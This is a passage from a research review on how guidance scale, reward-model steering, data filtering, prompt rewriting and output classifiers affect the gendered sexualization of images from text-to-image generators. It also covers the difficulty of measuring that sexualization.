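Users can often change the guidance scale w, which defaults to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Guidance aims to sample images x in proportion to p(x) · p(y|x)^w, where p(y|x) is the model's estimate of how well the image fits the prompt y. Raising p(y|x) to a power above 1 can turn a slight preference into a strong one, while w = 1 adds no exaggeration.

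Suppose that, before the prompt has any influence, there is one sexualized picture for every 20 others, and that the model scores a sexualized picture as 1.2 times as good a fit for "a photo of a woman" as an ordinary one, but only 0.8 times as good a fit for "a photo of a man". At w = 1, about 5.7% of the images of women and 3.8% of those of men would be sexualized. At w = 7.5, the shares would be about 16% and 0.9%. These numbers are invented, and real sampling follows the formula only approximately, but they show how changing w alone could widen the gap from about 2 percentage points to 15 with the same encoder.

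In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how the guidance scale changes the gender balance in images of occupations. They split a generator's bias into model bias, the bias at a reference guidance scale, and guidance bias, the change when the user moves away from that scale. For each of 33 occupations, they generated images at five guidance scales and used CLIP to label gender. With FLUX.2, the share of women differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points between the scales with the most and the fewest women.

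Guidance did not strengthen every stereotype. In FLUX.2 it increased the majority gender's share in 96% of tests of mostly male occupations but in only 40% of tests of mostly female ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the images the model produces from an empty prompt, which lean female. Guidance exaggerates the difference from those images, which pushes the output towards men. When the researchers adjusted the empty prompt's embedding to offset this, the 15.9 points fell to 8.4.

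Guidance exaggerates the difference between the prompt and the empty prompt, but an association score for the prompt alone leaves out the empty prompt. For sexualization, one would also want to know how closely the encoding of the empty prompt is associated with undress.

Changing the guidance scale can also undo debiasing. Kim and colleagues used existing methods to make two debiased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at the default scale. When they varied the scale, the share of women changed by 13 percentage points in one version and 19 in the other. A developer who reduces sexualization at one scale would therefore have to check others. The effect may be smaller in everyday use, because most of the guidance bias arises at low scales and many users stay near the default.

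### Steering the starting noise

A reward model scores an image for its quality, its fit to the prompt or how much people would like it. Developers use these scores to select training images, fine-tune generators and pick the best of several outputs. They can also use the scores to steer a generator without changing its weights. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) steered generators this way in *Bias at the End of the Score*, which provides the most direct evidence that a later stage can change how often a generator sexualizes people.

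The method relies on the fact that the starting noise partly determines the image. One draws random noise, generates an image and has the reward model score it. The program then works out which small change to the noise would raise the score, makes that change and generates the image again:

$$\epsilon_{k+1} = \epsilon_k + \eta\,\nabla_{\epsilon}\big[K(\epsilon_k) + \lambda R(G(\epsilon_k, p), p)\big]$$

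G is the generator, p the prompt and R the reward model. K is a penalty that limits changes to the noise, λ is the weight of the reward, and η is the step size. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran 100 of these steps per image. They used SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD, three generators that produce an image in a single denoising step.

They steered these generators with five reward models: PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP itself and an aesthetic predictor. As a control, they used a score that depends only on the amount of fine detail in an image and involves no training data.

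The prompts had the form "full body photo of a {race} {gender} person {verb} {object}". The researchers combined two genders, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 situations, such as eating a banana, holding a book or running on the beach. Some prompts left out race, the situation or both, so there were 504 combinations in all. The researchers didn't ask for sexual content in any prompt, though a few situations, such as being on the beach or sitting on a bed, make revealing clothes or a suggestive pose more likely.

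The researchers used two measures to compare how sexualized each image was before and after steering. An NSFW classifier rated images as neutral, low, medium or high, and the researchers counted everything except neutral as NSFW. A second program divided the person into regions and calculated skin exposure, the area of bare body skin as a share of all visible body skin, face, hair and clothing.

PickScore raised both measures more than any other reward model did, with all three generators. It increased the NSFW rate by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The increase in skin exposure was 2.3 times as large for female subjects as for male subjects. Pairing PickScore with PixArt-α DMD produced the largest rise in the NSFW rate, 25 points. In the published examples, clothes disappear and poses become sexual as the steering proceeds. With SD-Turbo,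 ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor also raised the NSFW rate more for female subjects than for male subjects.

The prompt, text encoder and denoiser were the same before and after steering, so the encoder's association score could not have changed, but the rate for women rose by 19 points. This is strong evidence against using the score to forecast a rate without knowing what else is in the system. It is weaker evidence against using the score to forecast which gender a generator will sexualize more, because steering widened the gap in the direction CLIP's associations would suggest.

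The classifier may flag women more readily than men, and counting even "low" images makes the measure sensitive. But the skin measure doesn't depend on judging what is sexual, and it shows a similar gender gap. The researchers steered only the noise, and only in one-step generators, which is a more important limit. Fine-tuning a generator on the same scores might have a similar effect, but they left other techniques to future work.

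### What CLIP held and what preference training added

PickScore's developers started from a CLIP model and trained it further on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which anonymous users of a web app entered prompts and chose the image they preferred. A rise in sexualized images with plain CLIP would therefore reflect associations that CLIP already had, and any additional rise with PickScore would reflect the users' choices.

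The comparison points towards preference training, since PickScore had the larger effect with every generator. The paper plots the values for plain CLIP without stating them, so it is hard to say how much larger. The two reward models may also have influenced the images with different strength, because the researchers used the default weights (0.05 for PickScore and 0.01 for CLIP) and the scores have different scales. A fairer test would adjust the weights until both models changed the images by about the same amount, then compare the NSFW rates.

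Preference training doesn't always have the same effect. HPS, like PickScore, comes from CLIP and human preferences, but it raised the NSFW rate less. Its developers had used a language model to edit the prompts, partly to remove bias. For ImageReward, human raters scored harmlessness as well as quality. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, found that ImageReward scored images from sexual prompts lower than images from ordinary news captions, whereas HPS scored them higher. A reward model's effect seems to depend on whose choices went into it and what the developers asked people to judge.

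For race, Abdel Magid and colleagues do report results for plain CLIP. They searched for starting noise that produced, for example, a Black female doctor from the prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", and then steered the image with a reward model. Of the images that initially showed non-White people, 36% showed White people after steering with CLIP and 89% after steering with HPS. This suggests that preference training can add a great deal to the bias already in CLIP, though the weights differed here too and the researchers used CLIP embeddings to classify race.

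Steering also changed the subject's gender when the prompt didn't specify it. Steering with CLIP turned more than 26% of the female subjects male, and steering with ImageReward more than 39%. If men are sexualized less often, this could lower a generator's overall rate of sexualized images even while the remaining women become more sexualized. A study that used prompts like "a doctor" and didn't separate the results by gender could mistake this for an improvement.

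Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested how the reward models score existing images. They paired prompts with sets of pictures in which the people differ mainly in race or gender, and calculated how much each attribute changed the score. The largest gender differences were mostly for occupations, and they tended to follow the actual share of women in each job. In one dataset, some sexualized descriptions, such as "seductive", also had large gender differences.

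These tests don't measure whether a reward model scores a sexualized picture of a woman higher than an ordinary one, so they can't show whether a model's scores predict the rise in sexualization. One could test this with the photographs Wolfe and colleagues used, which show the same women in a jumper and in underwear. Each reward model would score both versions against "a photo of a woman", and one could then check whether the models that score the underwear version higher also raise the NSFW rate most. Five reward models are too few for a reliable correlation, but both measurements would at least concern sexualization.

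### Filters on the training data

Removing sexual images from the denoiser's training data leaves the encoder's association score unchanged, but it can affect the output in more than one way.

In a post about DALL·E 2, OpenAI compared two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator. It trained both with the same settings, one on the original data and the other on data without images that classifiers had marked as sexual or violent. The version trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit content when people asked for it. OpenAI did not report how the two versions compared on sexualized outputs from ordinary prompts.

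The filter also removed more pictures of women than of men. Captions with the word "woman" became 14% less frequent and captions with "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggests the data may have shown women in more sexualized contexts and the classifiers may have been biased. If the two words had been equally common at first, women's share would have fallen only from 50% to about 48%. But the prompt "a ceo", which had already produced mostly men, now produced almost only men. OpenAI largely corrected the shift in word frequencies by giving more weight to the kinds of images the filter had removed too often.

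A filter can reduce the number of sexualized images by making images of women less sexualized or by making them rarer. Only the rate of sexualization among images of women can distinguish these effects.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this enlarged the training dataset and reduced the bias against generating women. The looser filters may also have let in more of the mildly suggestive pictures that a generator could reproduce from an ordinary prompt.

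Filtering images for beauty can instead raise the share that show women. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that rates images from their CLIP embeddings. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images that this model had scored highly enough. In a collection of about 1.2 billion images, those with captions mentioning women were more likely than average to score at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, while those with captions mentioning men were less likely than average to do so.

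More pictures of women don't necessarily mean more sexualized pictures. When Taylor and colleagues scored 81,444 artworks with the predictor, only 0.2% of nude paintings (3 of 1,923) reached 6.5, compared with 4.9% of portraits (693 of 14,112). At least for paintings, nudity doesn't seem to raise the predictor's scores. Photographs could be different, and steering SD-Turbo with this predictor raised the NSFW rate more for women than for men.

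### Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5

Doh and colleagues found a gap in NSFW rates between women and men in both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5. The versions differ in many respects besides filtering, so this result alone doesn't show that better filtering fails to close the gap.

| | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Filtered subsets of LAION-5B | Not disclosed |
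| Selection of images | Automatic filters for unsafe and unattractive images | NSFW classifiers, aesthetic ranking and removal of near-duplicates |
| Captions | Text from the web | Include captions written by a vision-language model |
| Text encoders | One CLIP model | Two CLIP models and T5 |
| Denoiser | Older architecture | New architecture at a different scale |

Doh and colleagues describe most of these differences but don't attribute the results to any one of them. If stricter filtering reduced sexualization and aesthetic ranking increased it, the two effects could cancel out. The encoders changed too, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the later stages from those of the encoders.

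The newer version does seem to have a larger gender difference in another respect. The researchers compared faces from prompts without any trait, such as "front photo of a White woman", with faces from prompts that asked for attractive or unattractive people. In version 2.1, faces from the plain prompts were mostly closer to the unattractive faces in CLIP's embedding space. In version 3.5, the women's faces were closer to the attractive ones, but the men's were not. Attractiveness is not sexualization, but this shows that a newer model with more carefully selected data can still have a stronger gender difference in its defaults.

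Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. In the study of "ugly" traits by Dinkar and colleagues, for example, images of women generated from neutral prompts had significantly lower NSFW ratings than those generated from negative prompts. A comparison of two generators could therefore give a different result with another mix of adjectives.

Comparing fine-tuned versions of a single model is cleaner, because they start from the same weights. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that a community version of SDXL produced sexual content more often than the original when prompts asked for it. With ordinary news captions, the five generators they tested almost never produced any. So tuning can change what a generator is capable of, but the study doesn't show that it changes the rate for ordinary prompts.

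### Prompt rewriting and output filters

In ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 rewrote the user's prompt and added details before passing it to DALL·E 3. The text encoder processed this longer version, so an association score for the user's words would have measured the wrong text. A rewritten prompt that describes a nurse's uniform specifies clothing that "a photo of a nurse" leaves open. A language model that has learned stereotypes could also add a revealing dress that the user never mentioned.

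Rewriting prompts can change the overall rate of sexualized images without affecting how the generator depicts women. In an early trial of DALL·E 3, most of the people in the images were white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to specify more varied people. Suppose a generator sexualizes 10% of its images of women and 2% of its images of men. If rewriting lowers women's share of the images from 70% to 50%, the overall rate falls from 7.6% to 6%, even though the rates for women and men stay the same.

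The early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images from harmless prompts, such as one about a person enjoying a picnic. OpenAI saw this with all genders but especially with women. It built a classifier to check every finished image. When the classifier flagged an image, the system generated it again, using the classifier to guide the denoiser away from sexual content. On prompts designed to provoke unintended suggestive images, the rate of such images fell to 0.7%. OpenAI does not give the rate before this change or separate rates for women and men.

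The classifier consists of a frozen CLIP image encoder and a small additional network. If CLIP places ordinary pictures of women closer to sexual content than those of men, the classifier may block harmless pictures of women more often. CLIP's association would then reduce the number of sexualized images of women that users see, even if it also made the generator produce more of them. In OpenAI's tests, the final classifier caught 94% of the sexual images from the early trial and wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless images in another test set.

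Output filters make a generator's bias harder for outsiders to detect. Suppose 20% of the images of women and 5% of those of men are sexualized, and a filter blocks 94% of the sexualized images and no others. Users would then see rates of about 1.5% and 0.3%. Women would still be several times as likely as men to be sexualized, but detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,000 images of each gender instead of about 70. An association score might still match the unfiltered output, but a researcher who can test only the finished product could easily find no relationship.

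## Whether sexualization is measured well enough to be predicted

If researchers count sexualized images badly, even a good association score will correlate poorly with the count. Researchers have identified these images using NSFW classifiers, detectors of naked body parts, measurements of bare skin, human ratings and reports from users. These methods can give different results for the same image, partly because they don't all measure the same thing.

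### Nudity, sexualization and objectification

Nudity is how much of the body is bare. Sexualization also depends on pose, clothing and framing, and objectification means treating a person as a body or body parts. An anatomical drawing shows nudity without sexualizing anyone. A photograph of a dressed woman in a suggestive pose on a bed sexualizes her. An advertisement that crops out a clothed woman's head objectifies her, even if her pose is ordinary.

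Wolfe and colleagues use association tests to study objectification and sexualization. Their emotion test measures whether CLIP associates feelings less with women in underwear than with fully clothed women, and their profession test uses sexual descriptions such as "person to kiss". Automatic measures of generated images mostly detect how much clothing is shown, which neither test is designed to predict. A low correlation between the emotion test and a count of nude images would therefore be weak evidence about whether CLIP's objectification carries over to the images.

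Measuring whether the image shows the person's face and an expression would match the emotion test better. For framing, psychologists use the face-ism index, which divides the height of the head by the visible height of the person. It is 1 for a tight headshot and about 0.13 for a full-length photograph, and one can set it to 0 for a headless torso. Ghosh and Caliskan noticed a difference in framing in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Although every prompt asked for a front-facing photo, the images of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American, Indian and Egyptian women emphasized breasts and hips. They did not measure framing separately.

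### What the automatic measures miss

An NSFW classifier assigns a category to the whole image. The detector that Wolfe and colleagues and Ghosh and Caliskan used has five: porn, sexy, hentai (sexual drawings in a Japanese style), other drawings and neutral. Clothing can strongly affect its scores. When *Large image datasets* added up the probabilities of the three sexual categories, ImageNet's class for bikinis averaged 0.859 out of 1. The class included 24 pictures confirmed to be by voyeurs on beaches. A high score doesn't distinguish these from photos in a clothing catalogue, which differ in how and why they were taken.

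Classifiers also have trouble judging nudity. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on artworks. They could not reliably distinguish artistic from pornographic nudity, even after further training. Their performance also varied with gender and artistic style. A classifier's error rate could therefore differ between a generator that often produces paintings and one that produces photographs.

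Nudity detectors such as NudeNet locate body parts and label them as exposed or covered. They miss sexual poses in ordinary clothes, and researchers must still decide which labels count as nudity. NudeNet has separate labels for male and female chests. If a researcher counts a bare female chest but not a bare male one, that choice alone can create a gender gap. If the researcher counts both, a shirtless man at a swimming pool is classified as sexualized.

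Abdel Magid and colleagues used skin exposure, the share of the visible person that is bare body skin, because it can reveal changes too small to alter a classifier's label. Face skin doesn't count as exposed, so an ordinary headshot doesn't count as undress. But framing affects the score only incidentally, by changing which parts of the person are visible. If body skin makes up 20% of the visible person, the face 10%, hair 10% and clothing 60%, skin exposure is 0.20, and cropping out the head raises it to 20/80, or 0.25. If the same person wears clothes that cover the whole body below the neck, skin exposure is 0 with or without the head, whatever the pose. A competitive swimmer would therefore score higher than almost any clothed person in a sexual pose.

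### Human ratings in "Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet"

People can judge pose, framing and clothing together, but their judgments depend on who they are and what they are asked. Dinkar and colleagues chose young raters who lived in the UK and often used visual social media, because they reasoned that lived experience shapes what people see as sexualized. Three raters scored each image from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work). The question covered "nudity or sexualised" images together, so the scores can't be used to distinguish nudity from sexualization.

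The paper's figure of 22% explicit content is the share of ratings in the upper half of the scale. Another 22% were 2 or 3, so counting every rating above 1 would double the figure to 44%. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.568, where 1 is perfect agreement. A common guideline is to require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Averaging the three ratings for each image reduces this problem, but studies that use different cut-offs can still report very different rates for the same images.

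The paper also reports that images of women from neutral prompts, such as "A woman with narrow lips", had the lowest ratings. The table shows how much higher each other group's average was, based on the researchers' interpretation of their results.

| Wording of the prompt | Women | Men | Nonbinary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 (baseline) | +0.05 | +0.43\* |
| Positive | +0.19 | +0.62\* | +0.25 |
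| Negative | +0.47\* | +0.49\* | +0.42\* |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the baseline (p < 0.05).

Images from neutral prompts about women were not rated more sexualized than images from neutral prompts about men. One would expect them to be if CLIP's association between women and sex carried over simply to the images. The significant difference among the images of women is between neutral and negative wording, but the difference between neutral and positive wording could be chance. Images of nonbinary people, which the paper singles out as more sexualized, had about the same average rating as images of men across the three wordings.

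However, the direction of these differences is uncertain. Dinkar and colleagues report a mean difference for each pair of groups but don't state which group they subtracted from which. They read a positive number as a higher rating for the first group, but the statsmodels function they name normally subtracts the first group from the second. If their table follows that convention, all the signs above are reversed, and neutral prompts about women produced the *most* sexualized images.

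Another of their results suggests that the signs may have been reversed. By their reading, flattering prompts made women look more "exaggeratedly ugly" than neutral prompts did, which they call contrary to expectations. With the signs reversed, flattering prompts made women look less ugly. The nine group averages would show which reading is correct. Until someone publishes them, the safest result is that women and men differed by only 0.05 points on a six-point scale for neutral prompts, because the size of that difference doesn't depend on the sign.

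The wording of the prompts also limits what this comparison can show. The positive words include "voluptuous" and "alluring", which come close to describing a sexualized image, and the neutral words include "curvy". Half of the images came from longer descriptions written by language models, which may have added details. A test of the association between "woman" and sex would need plainer prompts that differ only in gender.

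### When the judge also uses CLIP

If an association test and an output classifier both use CLIP, a correlation between their results may come from CLIP rather than from the generator. Suppose CLIP places ordinary pictures of female nurses closer to sexual language than it places ordinary pictures of female surgeons. The association score will be higher for nurses. A classifier that uses CLIP's image embeddings may also wrongly flag more pictures of nurses, and the score would then seem to predict sexualized outputs even if the generator sexualizes women in both jobs equally.

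The clearest case is Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which embeds the finished image with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and compares the result with the embeddings of a fixed list of sexual concepts. It flags the image if any cosine similarity is above a threshold. This is close to an association test on the output. Many other tools have some connection to CLIP.

| Classifier or filter | Connection to CLIP | Where it appears |
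|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | Uses OpenAI's CLIP | Kazemi and colleagues' inversion study |
| Q16, for inappropriate images | Uses OpenAI's CLIP | Poppi and colleagues' tests of Safe-CLIP |
| LAION-400M's NSFW label | Uses CLIP | Birhane and colleagues' audit |
| DALL·E 3's output classifier | Uses a CLIP image encoder | OpenAI's own tests |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Uses SigLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images much like CLIP | Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES* |
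| Four-level NSFW classifier | Indirect, through EVA, an image network trained to reproduce the features of CLIP-type models | Abdel Magid and colleagues' steering study |
| Five-category detector | None (uses MobileNet, a small image network) | Wolfe and colleagues; Ghosh and Caliskan |
| NudeNet | None | Poppi and colleagues' tests of Safe-CLIP |

This weakens one of the better pieces of evidence that the choice of encoder matters. Kazemi and colleagues adjusted images to match women's names, and the filter flagged far more of the images made with OpenAI's CLIP than of those made with models trained on LAION data. But the filter also uses an OpenAI model. An image adjusted to fit one OpenAI model may contain patterns that another places near sexual concepts, even if people would see nothing sexual in it. The flagged landscapes in that study make this a realistic concern. Human labels for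 a few hundred of the images would show how much of the difference remains.

The problem extends beyond sexual content. Wan and colleagues list eight studies that used CLIP as a classifier to label the people in generated images, and others that compared CLIP embeddings for the same purpose. They warn that both classifiers and human annotators can pass their biases on to the results.

Different error rates for women and men are enough to create a gap. In an invented example, 2% of a generator's images are sexualized for both genders, and the classifier catches 90% of these. It wrongly flags 8% of the harmless images of women and 4% of those of men. It will then flag 9.6% of the women's images and 5.7% of the men's. If one knows the error rates, one can recover the true rate with

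$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{s - f}$$

where s is the share of sexualized images that the classifier catches and f is the share of harmless images it wrongly flags. For women, this gives (0.096 − 0.08)/(0.90 − 0.08), or 2%, and for men it gives the same.

This correction requires people who don't know the association scores to label a random sample of each group's images. Estimating a false-positive rate of 4% to within 2 percentage points takes about 370 harmless images per group. If the study compares prompts, the researcher should also check whether the error rates rise with the association score, because a single correction for all women would not fix the nurse and surgeon problem.

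It is better to check CLIP's results against a network trained on a different task than against another version of CLIP, because models that learned from similar captions may share biases. In their study of attractiveness, Doh and colleagues repeated their CLIP analysis with ArcFace, a network trained to recognize faces. In Stable Diffusion 2.1's images, both CLIP and ArcFace showed the strongest link between attractiveness and positive traits for Asian women, with scores of 0.084 and 0.099, respectively. Because the two networks learned different tasks, this result is unlikely to be due to CLIP alone. For sexualization, a researcher could compare a CLIP-based classifier with NudeNet, skin exposure and human ratings.

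A classifier that doesn't use CLIP may still have been trained on web images in which women appear in sexual contexts more often than men. It could then make the same kind of mistake as CLIP, so human labels remain necessary.

### Women of color and reports from other regions

The 2023 results for women of color in Stable Diffusion 2.1 come from a classifier without CLIP, but the reported scores are inconsistent. Ghosh and Caliskan report average "sexy" and "neutral" scores for women from 11 countries. The detector's probabilities add up to 1 across its five categories, so these two averages can't total more than 1 for the same images. The reported averages exceed that limit for nine of the 11 countries, including Colombia, where they are 0.73 and 0.51. The researchers must have calculated them in some way that the paper doesn't explain, so the exact values deserve little trust.

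The order of the countries is more credible because it doesn't rest on the scores alone. Ghosh and Caliskan also looked at the images, and they first noticed the pattern because Stable Diffusion's safety filter was replacing some pictures of Latin American women with black squares. The filter blocked 11% of the images for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru. A study that counts sexualized images could include all of the blocked ones or none of them, so its rate for these countries would be uncertain by 11 percentage points before any other error. Because the filter uses CLIP, some of the blocked images may be harmless.

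Ghosh and Caliskan anticipate the objection that the detector may be biased. They reply that it probably understates the problem, because in the study by Wolfe and colleagues it missed images that human raters considered sexualized. That is a reasonable argument about the overall rate, but a detector that misses images overall can still exaggerate the difference between groups. The earlier check also covered only light-skinned people, and nobody seems to have measured the detector's error rates for Latin American or Indian women.

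More recent work on race and region has not filled this gap. Abdel Magid and colleagues named race in many of their prompts, but their main results on sexualization compare female with male subjects. Rastogi and colleagues collected reports from people in regions that earlier research had mostly ignored. More than 500 students at four universities in India, Ghana and Nigeria looked for harmful images from seven generators and submitted over 26,000 pairs of prompts and images. The generators included Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, so the reports partly concern older models.

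Participants in several regions found sexual content in images whose prompts didn't ask for it. One participant reported "sexual intimacy" in a picture of two people sharing an umbrella in the rain. The prompt "Priest sleeping with a sister" produced a naked priest and nun, although the words could mean that both were asleep. An NSFW classifier might catch the naked priest and nun, but most studies would probably count the umbrella picture as harmless.

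Rastogi and colleagues also ran ShieldGemma 2, Google's image safety classifier, on the submitted images. Of the images that participants had marked as sexually explicit, it rated 85% as safe, compared with 49% of those they had marked as violent. The classifier may have missed a lot of sexual content, but the umbrella example suggests that participants' broader standard explains at least part of the disagreement. A study that relied on the classifier would have missed most of the images these participants considered sexually explicit.

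These reports can't give a rate of sexualization for any region, because participants saw a grid of 12 images for each prompt and submitted only the ones they considered harmful. The organizers also sensibly discouraged short prompts such as "Indian woman", since they wanted to find less familiar problems, but this left out the kind of prompt that Ghosh and Caliskan had tested. To get a rate, researchers could generate a few hundred images from each of the submitted neutral prompts and have people from the same regions rate all of them.

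### Rare outcomes and the choice of prompts

How often sexualized images appear depends heavily on the prompts, so the same generator could look safe in one study and unsafe in another. In Wolfe and colleagues' test of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the classifier flagged up to 40% of the images of girls, but in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' study, ordinary news captions produced almost no sexual content. The framing requested in the prompt also matters. Dinkar and colleagues asked for a full-length photo, which can show revealing clothes, while Doh and colleagues asked for a "front photo", which is more likely to show only a face.

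Low rates are hard to estimate. If 2 of 100 images from a prompt are sexualized, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6% to 7%. Two prompts with the same observed rate could therefore differ tenfold in their true rates. A prompt with a true rate of 1% produces no sexualized images in more than a third of samples of that size.

This noise can hide a real relation between association scores and outputs. The table applies the earlier correction for unreliable measures to three invented studies. In each, the true correlation across prompts is 0.5, the association score has no measurement error, and the true rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of half the average rate.

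| Average rate | Images per prompt | Expected correlation | Prompts needed | Total images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 0.47 | 34 | 3,400 |
| 2% | 100 | 0.29 | 91 | 9,100 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 0.46 | 36 | 36,000 |

If the average rate is 2%, a study of 34 prompts with 100 images each would probably find no significant correlation, even though the relation is as strong as in the first row. Detecting it would take far fewer additional images if they came from new prompts rather than the same ones, provided the new prompts are really different. Classifier errors would raise all these numbers.

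Comparisons between women and men have the same problem. Reliably distinguishing a 2% rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 images per gender, compared with about 200 for the earlier example of 20% and 10%. A study with 200 images of each gender could easily miss a twofold difference if the generator rarely sexualizes anyone.

Researchers can get more information from the same number of images by using prompts for full-length pictures in everyday settings, where the rate of sexualized images is likely to be higher. They could also run a pilot study and keep the prompts that produce some sexualized images. They would then need new images for the main analysis, because some prompts will have passed the pilot by luck and their rates will fall the second time. The result would apply only to prompts like the ones they chose, and most of the prompts people write may be closer to the news captions.
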